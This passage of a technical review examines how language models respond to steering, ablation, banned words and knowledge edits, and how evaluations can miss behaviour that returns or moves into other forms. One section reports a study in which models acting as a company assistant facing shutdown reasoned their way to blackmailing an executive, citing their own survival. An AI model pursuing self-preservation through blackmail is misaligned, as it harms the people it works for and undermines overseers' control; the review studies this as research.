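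Models may still be able to detect a vector directly. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected concept and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reproduced this detection in large open models, which often detected that something was unusual but could not reliably identify the concept.

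Lindsey counts such a report as introspection only if the model couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. He gives the example of a steered model that recognises its obsession after a few sentences, which doesn't count. The restarts don't count either, because the text the model has already written is enough to produce them.

### Recoveries without comment

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on silent returns by measuring separately whether a model goes back to its usual behaviour and whether it recognises inserted text as foreign. They found simple questions on which a model's preference was stable, such as whether it would choose independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice and recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference. Afterwards, they asked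 the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice while still claiming the inserted text as its own in 28 per cent of cases when the text was an earlier turn, 25 per cent when it was a passage of reasoning, and 12 per cent when it was the first 25 or so words of the current answer. In 28 per cent of cases where the opening of the answer was inserted, the model correctly said that the text was not its own but had followed it anyway. Across the models, types of text and directions that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between detecting inserted text and departing from it was only 0.08.

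They also found that rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much better at identifying it as foreign but had little consistent effect on whether the models followed it. That depended much more on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

The percentages come from questions of taste asked without steering, so they don't directly measure how often a steered model recovers silently. They show that a count of explicit restarts can miss many returns to normal behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues had no usable measure of silent recovery because their looser judge proved unreliable, so the 3.8 per cent figure covers only one visible kind of recovery. The smaller models could in principle recover nearly as often as Llama-3.3-70B but with fewer explicit restarts.

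### Staying on topic after a restart

Once the model has restarted and written a few sensible sentences about probability, those sentences make more of the same likely. This alone might keep the answer on topic despite the steering. To test it, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 restart episodes from Llama-3.3-70B and compared three kinds of text, all written with the steering on:

| Text scored | Average score |
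|---|---|
| A steered answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| A steered continuation of an on-topic prefix | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

For the second row, they had the model write an on-topic passage without steering, the same length as the text that followed the restart in the original answer. They put this passage at the start of a new answer, turned steering on, and scored only the text the model wrote after it. A simpler judge scored this text for relevance, so these scores are not comparable with the 30-point average for first attempts.

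The prefix raised the score by nearly 22 points, so sensible words in the recent context clearly help the model stay on topic under steering. The model's own text after a restart scored nearly 46 points more than the answers with no prefix, about 2.1 times the gain from the prefix. The researchers conclude that the recent on-topic context explains about half of the quality after a restart. For the rest, they suggest that the model's own correction may be more useful context than a generic passage, that the act of correcting may activate other internal mechanisms, or that the model may use the vector itself as information about which direction to suppress.

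The third idea would require the model to know something about the vector's content. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect an anomaly without identifying it, which makes this less likely, although a model might suppress a direction it can't name.

The difference between the third row and the first two may simply reflect how the cases were selected. McKenzie and colleagues define endogenous resistance as a restart whose last attempt scores higher than the first, and they describe the 447 cases as episodes of it. By that definition, they chose these cases because the text after the restart was good. The third row appears to use that same text, while the first two rows use new steered answers that nobody had selected for quality.

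An average over successful restarts will always look better than an average over all restarts. In the main experiment, 51 per cent of restarts improved. If the same share applies here, the average for all restarts depends on how badly the other 49 per cent did:

| Assumed average for unsuccessful restarts | Average for all restarts | Lead over the on-topic prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
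| 10 | 32.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 37.7 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 42.6 | 12.2 |

The reported lead is 24.1 points. Steered answers with no prefix averaged only 8.7 on this judge, so it is quite possible that unsuccessful restarts averaged 5 or 10. Selection could then account for nearly all of the lead. If unsuccessful restarts averaged 30, it could account for only half. The calculation is also rough because the main experiment produced only about 185 restarts that improved, so more than half of the 447 episodes must come from other runs, where the success rate may have been different.

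Restarts may succeed more often with easy questions or weak vectors, but those advantages should raise all three scores because the matched design uses the same episodes in every row. The design cannot remove the effect of luck in a particular answer. If the model would have recovered in one out of three attempts at the same point, the third row contains the attempt that worked.

The on-topic prefix may also have been at a disadvantage because it was as long as the whole passage after the restart and could already have answered the question. Once the model has fully explained how to fold a fitted sheet, it has little left to say about sheets, so the steering can more easily influence what it writes next. The text after a restart, by contrast, usually contains the explanation itself.

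Both problems have the same remedy. The researcher takes every restart, successful or not, cuts the answer just after "Wait, I made a mistake!", and has the model write several new continuations with the steering on. For comparison, she replaces the off-topic text and the restart phrase with a short on-topic opening and again generates several continuations with the steering on. Neither set has been filtered, and in both the model still has to answer the question. If the restart phrase still leads to better text, the correction contributes something that ordinary on-topic words don't.

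Until then, the claim that on-topic context helps is better supported than the claim that the model resists in some further way. The first claim comes from comparing two sets of fresh answers, while the second depends on a comparison with text that had probably already passed a quality test.

### Features involved in restarting

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for parts of the model that contribute to restarts. They took one normal answer to each of the 38 questions and shuffled the answers, so that an explanation of compound interest might follow a question about omelettes. They found 26 features by comparing the model's activations on matched and mismatched pairs, then repeated the steering experiment with these features set to zero.

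After the ablation, restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent of answers, and restarts that improved the answer fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. With nearly 4,900 answers in each condition, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. The average score of first attempts hardly changed, from 26.3 to 27.4, so the ablation didn't reduce restarts simply by making first attempts better or worse.

As a control, they removed three other sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. The rate of restarts that improved was 4.2 per cent, slightly higher than with no features removed, so removing similarly active features is not enough to reduce such restarts.

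It is less clear what the 26 features do. Their automatic labels include hesitation in speech, transitions around technical definitions and the acknowledgements sections of academic texts. Eighteen were more active on mismatched answers, as detectors of off-topic text should be, though for some of them the difference was negligible. The other eight were more active on matched answers. On 20 new questions, removing either group reduced the rate of successful restarts:

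| Features removed | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| The 18 more active on mismatched answers | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| The 8 more active on matched answers | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| All 26 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Removing all 26 had a smaller effect than removing either group alone, which is odd if each group contributes separately. But each condition had only about 240 answers, so the last column represents roughly 12, 8, 7 and 9 successes. These counts are better evidence of some effect on new questions than of any ranking of the groups.

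The features were also more active while the answer was off topic. In 146 answers with successful restarts, their average activity during the off-topic passage was 4.4 times the level in answers that were correct from the start. After the restart, it fell to 2.1 times that level. Much of this is expected, since the researchers found the features by comparing matched and mismatched answers. The pattern still fits well with the prefill result. The search used ordinary unsteered answers, so it could only find features that respond to the text, and removing those features makes restarts under steering rarer.

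Most restarts still occurred with these 26 features ablated. Other features may always perform the same function, or they may take over within the same forward pass when the 26 are missing. This kind of compensation occurs in other ablation experiments.

### More restarts, with no better odds

An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect than the ablation. McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7 per cent of its answers, up from 7.4 per cent, and the restart improved the answer in 14.8 per cent, up from 3.8 per cent. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so unsuccessful restarts also became more common, rising from 3.6 to 16.9 per cent of answers.

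The researchers tried five other instructions. In one, they told the model that a feature was steering its output, gave the feature's label, and told the model to ignore it. All five helped Llama-3.3-70B, but the general instruction to watch for going off topic gave the largest gains, though it contained no information about the vector. This makes more sense if restarts depend on checking the text. It also fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a similar model compares its answer with the stored request when it has to report on that answer.

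McKenzie and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because the instruction may simply make phrases such as "Wait, that's not right" more likely. Running the same instruction without steering would help test this. If the model then interrupted sound answers, part of the rise would come from a tendency to restart rather than from recognising errors. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related instruction, which warned models that someone might have inserted text. The models detected and resisted insertions more often, but they also disowned more of their own text.

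*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct if the same errors came from a user or another outside source. They seldom produce correction markers after their own errors, and adding a marker, even "But" or "However", leads them to correct more. This is some evidence that the phrase itself matters, so an instruction that makes the model write "Wait" could lead to real corrections, even if at first it only changes the probability of one word.

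Training had a similar effect to prompting. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic answers that began off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered the question. In one example, an explanation of how to add fractions starts with Roman aqueducts. They trained the model only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to wander off topic. They mixed these examples with normal answers in nine proportions, from 10 to 90 per cent, and reset the steering strength for each model.

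The more corrections there were in the training data, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that led to an improvement stayed flat. This was true even though the training examples used the same 38 questions as the test and included good answers to all of them.

One explanation is that the 8-billion-parameter model learned to write a correction without learning to recognise or avoid the problem. Another is that the continued steering limits how good any second attempt can be. The prefill control gives the second explanation some support, because Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in about 95 per cent of restarts when the steering was off. But Llama-3.3-70B is a different model, and the 8-billion-parameter model may also have had limits of its own. Neither model was trained to correct itself with a vector active, and such training might teach a skill that the synthetic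 examples couldn't.

Training a model to detect steering doesn't necessarily help it resist. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report when they were being steered. The best detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms. Yet on a set of factual questions, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before fine-tuning.

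## Ablation: compensation inside the model and return in the text

When researchers switched off 26 features that seemed to help Llama-3.3-70B restart off-topic answers, most of the restarts remained. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing features. This kind of compensation happens while the model computes a single token, so it is separate from whether an ablated behaviour returns later in the text.

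### Compensation within a single token

The best-known early evidence comes from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated individual layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

They measured a layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect, which is how much the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream raises the score of the model's top answer by itself. The second was how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. Ablation should lower the score by at least as much as the direct effect, because later layers may also depend on that vector. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect.

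In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top answer. Several late MLPs that had been pushing the top answer's score down also pushed it down less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it had not learned to cope with missing parts in that way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text. A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Rushing and Nanda compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on it:

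self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect of the head)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. A researcher replaces the head's output with what it produced on unrelated text, so its contribution drops to about zero, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3 of the 0.5 lost. If the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens, the ablation would lower the correct one's probability from 50 to 45 per cent. Without compensation, it would fall to 38 per cent.

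They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was seldom complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. An average of 60 per cent repair could therefore come from a head whose effect the model restores fully on some tokens and hardly at all on others.

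### Where the compensation comes from

Part of it comes from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. If S is that size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then for a head in the last layer, with nothing else downstream,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the ablation shrinks the vector so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

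The vector tends to shrink because components that favour the same token write in similar directions, so removing one shortens their sum. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, replacing its output with output from unrelated text shrank the vector about 91 per cent of the time, and setting the output to zero shrank it every time. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent, so cases where rescaling made the loss worse counted as zero.

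Some of the remaining self-repair comes from neurons that had been partly cancelling the ablated head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons do much of it at any one token. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved vary with the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

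Rushing and Nanda also consider a process closer to real replacement. If each layer reduces the error remaining in the model's current guess, several heads may do the same job, and the earliest one usually does it first. Ablating that head leaves the error for a later head to reduce. This would explain why some heads copy a name into the answer only after a researcher has ablated the heads that normally do so. But they note that other kinds of head don't seem to have such substitutes. They also warn that ablation puts a network into states that no input may ever produce, so some apparent repair may be an artifact of the method.

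### A repair or a balance already in place

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly anti-erasure on a larger scale. In their account, some components, which they call counterweights, oppose a signal all the time, and ablating the signal only exposes this opposition.

A single ablation cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on when something is missing. In this invented example, each number is a later neuron's contribution to the right answer at a given strength of the earlier signal:

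| Strength of the earlier signal | Counterweight | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 2 |

Removing the signal raises the contribution by 2 in both columns, but the columns differ in the intact model and at half strength. The counterweight's contribution turns positive in the bottom row because the counterweight still opposes the signal, which by then favours the wrong answer.

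Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. For such a neuron, let a be its activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the statement's opposite, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose

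λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

If a is 6 and a′ is 2, the normal value gives λ = 1, the midpoint 4 gives λ = 0, and the opposite statement's value gives λ = −1. Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, gives λ = −2. This pushes the neuron twice as far from the midpoint towards "false" as a false statement would, rather than only removing its information about truth. For a pair with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −8. Some of the noise in earlier measurements may come from researchers unknowingly using a different λ for every prompt.

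They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict at each dose and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a component that passes the signal on. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9 per cent of the response range.

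A pure backup should contribute nothing until something is missing, so the opposition in the intact model is the better evidence against one. The straight lines are weaker evidence because each point averages over hundreds of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, and those doses were evenly spread, the average would also be a straight line. Plotting individual statements would show whether this happens.

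Ahmad and colleagues also predicted the size of the slope from the weights alone, by comparing the direction the earlier neuron writes in with the directions the later component reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model, which supports the view that the coupling is a fixed property of the network. But the comparison predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, and it could not distinguish counterweights from components that pass the signal on.

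The released-counterweight and backup accounts can both describe the same component. For example, a component with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.2 contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.3 after the signal is removed, so it helps in both cases, but more after removal. Its negative slope makes it a counterweight, but it also behaves like the attention layer that became more important in Chinchilla.

The accounts do disagree about rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked to it, but they swapped in the activation from an opposite statement, which need not shrink the final vector as removing a head does. The estimate of 30 per cent could therefore be right for ordinary ablation. They also chose their 81 components for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among all components could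 be quite different. A smaller test on GPT-2 Small, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, suggests that the pattern is not confined to verdicts. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

### Why a single token cannot show a return

All of these experiments measure effects only on the next token, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open what happens when a model writes at length. Even a complete account of compensation would not answer that question. If the ablation stays on, compensation recurs at every token, so it weakens the ablation's effect from the first word onwards but gives no reason to expect the effect to fade as the text grows.

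A suppressed behaviour can reappear even if the ablation's effect hasn't weakened, because a longer answer has more places where it can occur. Longer answers are more likely to collapse for the same reason. If an ablation leaves a constant 4 per cent chance of doubt at each paragraph break, an answer with 36 breaks has a 1 − 0.96³⁶ = 77 per cent chance of containing at least one doubt. To show that the effect weakens as the answer goes on, a researcher needs the rate of doubt at each position.

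The opposite mistake is also possible. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later attention layer replaces only the lost push towards the top answer or also the information that the ablated layer would have passed on. If it replaces only the push, the next token could be right while a token 50 places later is wrong because that information is missing.

### Checking that moves out of sight

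A behaviour may also come back in a form that the researcher isn't counting. The clearest illustration involves steering and banned words, not ablation. Vitenko compared several ways of reducing doubt in Qwen3-1.7B on 400 mathematics questions. The bans stopped the model from writing eight English words such as "Wait" and "However", either at the start of a paragraph or anywhere:

| Method | Doubt paragraphs removed | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
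|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, full strength | 89.9% | 32.2% | −3.1 points |
| Steering, half strength | 83.0% | 29.8% | −1.6 points |
| Words banned at paragraph openings | 88.5% | 24.8% | −2.6 points |
| Words banned everywhere | 99.1% | 30.5% | −5.1 points |

Full-strength steering saved slightly more tokens than the ban applied everywhere, even though it left ten times as many doubt paragraphs. The model probably continued some of its checking under the ban without the usual words, so the count of doubt paragraphs would miss it. A model that cannot write "but" or "however" may also need longer sentences to say the same thing.

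The model went on checking in Chinese in a problem about the area of an ellipse. Without any intervention, it found the answer, 15π, and then checked it repeatedly, with 13 doubt paragraphs in 3,682 tokens. With the doubt words banned at paragraph openings, the counter found no doubt, but it missed a Chinese sentence that translates as "But let me check carefully once more". With half-strength steering, the counter again found no doubt, but the model still made one geometric check without introducing it with a doubt word. All three answers were correct. A single problem cannot show how often checking shifts to forms the counter misses, but it does show that the model can still check its answer when the count is zero.

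The switch into Chinese in 37 per cent of steered answers to competition problems is weaker evidence, because the model may have been calculating rather than checking in many of them. Measuring how much of the switching the steering caused would also require the rate in unsteered answers to the same problems. Accuracy on these problems fell from 50 to 43 per cent, so some useful checks probably disappeared rather than moving into Chinese, unless the steering harmed the reasoning in another way. The same caution applies to refusals, because ablation can change the form of a refusal without ending it.

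### Deleting a sentence and resampling the rest

A more direct way to study return is to remove an idea from the text and see whether the model writes it again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with four reasoning models. They leave the activations alone and change only the text, so their method measures how strongly the rest of the reasoning leads back to an idea. Their resilience score works as follows:

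1. Choose a sentence in a finished piece of reasoning. Delete it and everything after it, and let the model write on from there.
2. Use a second network to turn each sentence into a vector, and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the match is closer than a set threshold, the idea has come back. Add one to the score, cut the text just before the match, and let the model write on again.
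4. Stop when no new sentence is close enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose we delete the sentence "I should check the area again", and the model writes "Let me verify the area" three sentences later. We delete that too, and the model writes "The area needs another look." After a third deletion, it goes straight to the answer. The idea came back twice, so its score is 2.

In the main experiment, each model played a company's AI assistant that reads emails revealing an executive's affair and his plan to shut it down. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that ended in blackmail and scored how persistent each type of sentence was. Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models and came back about one to four times. Sentences that planned the blackmail were more persistent.

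They also measured how much an idea matters once it is gone for good. For this they kept only the continuations in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence ever reappeared, and compared the outcomes with those of the original text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D = Σ p(outcome without the idea) × ln [p(outcome without the idea) / p(outcome with it)]

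With two outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 60 to 57 per cent gives D = 0.57 × ln(0.57/0.60) + 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.40) ≈ 0.002. Removing self-preservation sentences gave values between about 0.001 and 0.003, which is almost no effect. Removing planning sentences had a larger effect. Under a simpler measure, which deleted a sentence once and allowed its idea to return later, all the sentence types had fairly similar importance. A single removal can make something look unimportant because the model restores it, both in the text and inside the network.

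The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for planning. A model can hardly send a blackmail email without first writing something like a plan for it. Keeping only the continuations without such a plan therefore discards most of those that end in blackmail, whether or not the deleted sentence caused anything. This selection would inflate the estimated effect of planning sentences. It is less of a problem for statements about survival, because a model can omit them whatever the outcome.

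The score also depends on where the deleted sentence was, because an earlier deletion leaves more text to follow and so more opportunity for the model to write something similar, by chance or otherwise. To correct for this, a researcher could count how often similar sentences appear in newly generated reasoning of the same length on an unrelated topic.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues removed the cause of a bias but kept the text it had produced. They found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, drew a model towards a wrong answer. They took reasoning that the model had written under the hint without mentioning it, cut it off after each sentence, and let the model continue from each cut with no hint in the prompt. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the biased reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual.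 The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often with the hint than without it.

Similarly, restoring an ablated component may not immediately make a model express doubt again if it has already written a long, confident argument.

Researchers could also use the resilience score to test whether doubt returns while the ablation is still on. They would take reasoning from the intact model, delete a sentence that expresses doubt, and have the model continue from that point repeatedly, with the component ablated in half the runs. If doubt returns as often with the ablation as without it, the ablation isn't suppressing doubt where the reasoning calls for it. If doubt returns less often, the difference shows how much the ablation still suppresses it at that point in the text. The method for comparing sentences would have to work across languages, though, because the English-trained network that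 Macar and colleagues used would probably have missed the Chinese check in the ellipse problem.

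## Edited facts in long passages and chains of reasoning

A knowledge edit stays in the weights, so it can act on every token the model writes, unlike steering applied only at the start of an answer. An edited model can still state the new fact and contradict it in the next sentence. Most tests of editing would miss this because they check only the first few tokens after a fixed prompt.

Editing benchmarks check only short answers because of how they store facts. Each entry has a subject, a relation and a short object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Rome". The researcher edits the object, gives the model the start of the sentence and checks whether the new object comes next. Software can do this by comparing tokens, so nobody has to read the output. The other standard tests, which use reworded prompts or prompts about unrelated facts, also check only a short answer.

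### Feeding the model the correct tokens

Many of these tests use teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the researcher appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole string, and records which token it predicts at each position of the answer. The model therefore predicts the third token of the answer with the correct first two in front of it, even if it would have generated different ones.

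Teacher forcing can give an edited model credit for an answer it would not have generated. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and that each name is one token. If the edited model's first choice is "Walter", then in free generation it would continue from "Walter" and name the wrong man. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies "Horacio" regardless, and the model then predicts the next token. If it predicts "Coppola", it scores 50 per cent. The test also ends at the last token of the target, so nothing the model would write afterwards can lower the score.

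In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared conventional scoring with free generation on QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions. They edited three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, one fact at a time, and tested only questions that the unedited model had got wrong. Success averaged about 96 per cent with conventional scoring. With free generation, Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 38.5 per cent across six editing methods. Scores on an older benchmark, CounterFact, also fell, from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

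The average success rate was 38.5 per cent, but rates varied widely by method. GRACE, which keeps edits in a lookup table outside the original weights, succeeded on 1.2 per cent of questions, and WISE, which stores them in a side memory, succeeded on 21.6 per cent. The other four methods averaged 52 per cent.

The two ways of scoring differ in four ways, and free generation is only one of them. Yang and colleagues varied the four separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged in a table where each row adds one change to the row above. The last column averages five methods, including WISE, GRACE and ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP.

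| Scoring | ROME | WISE | GRACE | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| Add a task instruction to the prompt | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 80.5% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Let a judge model grade the answer | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 54.5% |
| Let the answer run to a natural stop | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 34.4% |

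Removing teacher forcing lowers the score by 19 points on average here, and letting the answer run on lowers it by another 20. How much of the drop is attributed to each change depends on which is made first, as it does when researchers divide a steering effect between cache and text. Without the task instruction, removing teacher forcing lowers the score by only 4 points, while letting the answer run on lowers it by 61, probably because the test question is then identical to the one used for the edit. The model usually gets the first token right, so teacher forcing has no error to correct, but the model also tends not to stop after the answer.

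Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of GRACE and WISE mainly to false statements that follow a correct answer. The table supports this for WISE, but GRACE had already fallen to 0.3 per cent before the answers were allowed to run longer. GRACE seldom gives the new answer once the prompt changes.

An edited model can also fail in several ways after giving the correct answer. One answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, so its output broke down but the new fact remained. Another gave the right name and then moved on to an unrelated fact about the same person. Neither went back to its old answer, but a judge that only marks answers right or wrong may mark both wrong. Comparing these answers with the unedited model's would show how much of the rambling the edit caused.

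*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tests more directly for reversion. It counts an edit as successful only if the first 50 or so tokens contain the new answer and not the old one. A model that gives the new answer and then reverts fails this test, but so would a model that wrote "The tower is in Rome, not Paris."

### From short answers to whole passages

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (LEME), by Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), was the first systematic test of edits in paragraph-length text. For each edit, they asked the model to write two passages independently, one about the edited subject and one about a related subject. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the related subject would be the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. They chose the subject that shared the most properties with the edited one in Wikidata, a public database.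 Each prompt also listed topics to cover, such as the city or nearby landmarks, so the model could not easily avoid the edited fact. The dataset has 7,389 such pairs.

Human raters scored passages for 12 edits on a seven-point scale. They judged whether the text reflected the new fact, preserved other facts, contradicted itself, kept to its subject and read naturally. The raters agreed only weakly, at about 0.35 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about the new fact, at 0.55, and no more than chance about self-contradiction.

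To score more passages, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller language model on ratings from GPT-4 and then on the human ones. They used it to compare five editing methods on 300 edits. ROME, MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning all change the weights. MEMIT spreads its change over several layers, and MEND uses a second network to work out the change. The fifth method, IKE, puts the new fact in the prompt. These are average ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat:

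| Method | New fact, main passage | New fact, related passage | Other facts, main passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

ROME's passages were rated 5.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how well they reflected the new fact. The standard deviation was 2.6, almost the largest possible for that average, so nearly all the passages must have scored close to 1 or close to 7. An average of 5.4 then means that about 73 per cent reflected the new fact clearly and 27 per cent hardly at all.

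By the same reasoning, about 20 per cent of passages from the unedited model already reflected the "new" fact, because some of the edits stated things the model had already learned. The effect of ROME is therefore closer to 53 percentage points than to 73.

ROME and MEMIT also damaged facts that should have stayed the same, which Rosati and colleagues call factual drift. Both methods lowered the rating for these facts by at least 1.5 points, while IKE hardly changed it.

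Success on the usual short tests hardly predicted success in these passages. The correlations with the rating for the new fact were between 0.10 and 0.17, and those for preserving other facts or avoiding self-contradiction were close to zero. Noise in the ratings explains only part of this. If the ratings for the new fact had a reliability of 0.55, like the human ratings, a true correlation of 0.23 would appear as 0.17. Short-test scores near 100 per cent may also vary too little to show a strong correlation. The human raters did not agree with one another about self-contradiction, so a correlation near zero there is almost no evidence about the short tests.

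Rosati and colleagues also read 200 of the lowest-rated passages. In one, the model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. In another, an edit had changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia. The model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of that name, born in the 1980s, while the related passage still described the original Guimard. The edit seems to have created a second person instead of changing a fact about the first. Because these examples come from the lowest-rated passages, they can't be used to estimate how often edits fail in these ways.

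Evaluations have since moved towards longer, freely generated text. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free decoding as a core measure, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests whether edits hold through passages such as full biographies. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests each edit with the original question, a paraphrase and detailed sub-questions, which can show whether the model learned the parts of the edit or only its wording. However, much of this work still measures similarity to a reference text, and a text can closely resemble its reference while contradicting it.

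### Editing a long text into the model

In LEME, the new fact is short, and the model has to stay consistent with it in a passage it writes. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses new knowledge that is itself a long text, such as a news story, a proof or a piece of code.

Methods such as ROME and MEMIT first pick one key token in the prompt X. They then search for the shift δ in that token's internal vector h that makes the target text Y most probable:

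δ = the value that minimises −log P(Y | X, with h + δ in place of h)

Finally, these methods change the weights so that the model produces the shifted vector by itself. In effect, this builds a one-token steering vector into the model. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why this approach should fail on long target texts. The model may initially assign the text such a low probability that no shift at one token can make it the most likely output, and the shift's influence weakens with distance from that token. In their tests, MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, became much less effective once the target exceeded 30 tokens.

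Success would decline somewhat with length even if the influence stayed constant, because a longer text gives the model more chances to get a token wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how much the target's probability changed when they disturbed the prompt, and found that it changed less for longer targets. This supports their second reason better than the drop in success alone does.

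AnyEdit divides the target text into chunks. For each chunk, the researcher feeds the model the prompt and the correct earlier chunks, then shifts the vector at the last token before the chunk to make that chunk probable. The researcher then updates the weights to reproduce all the shifts, so the edit acts on the model again every few dozen words.

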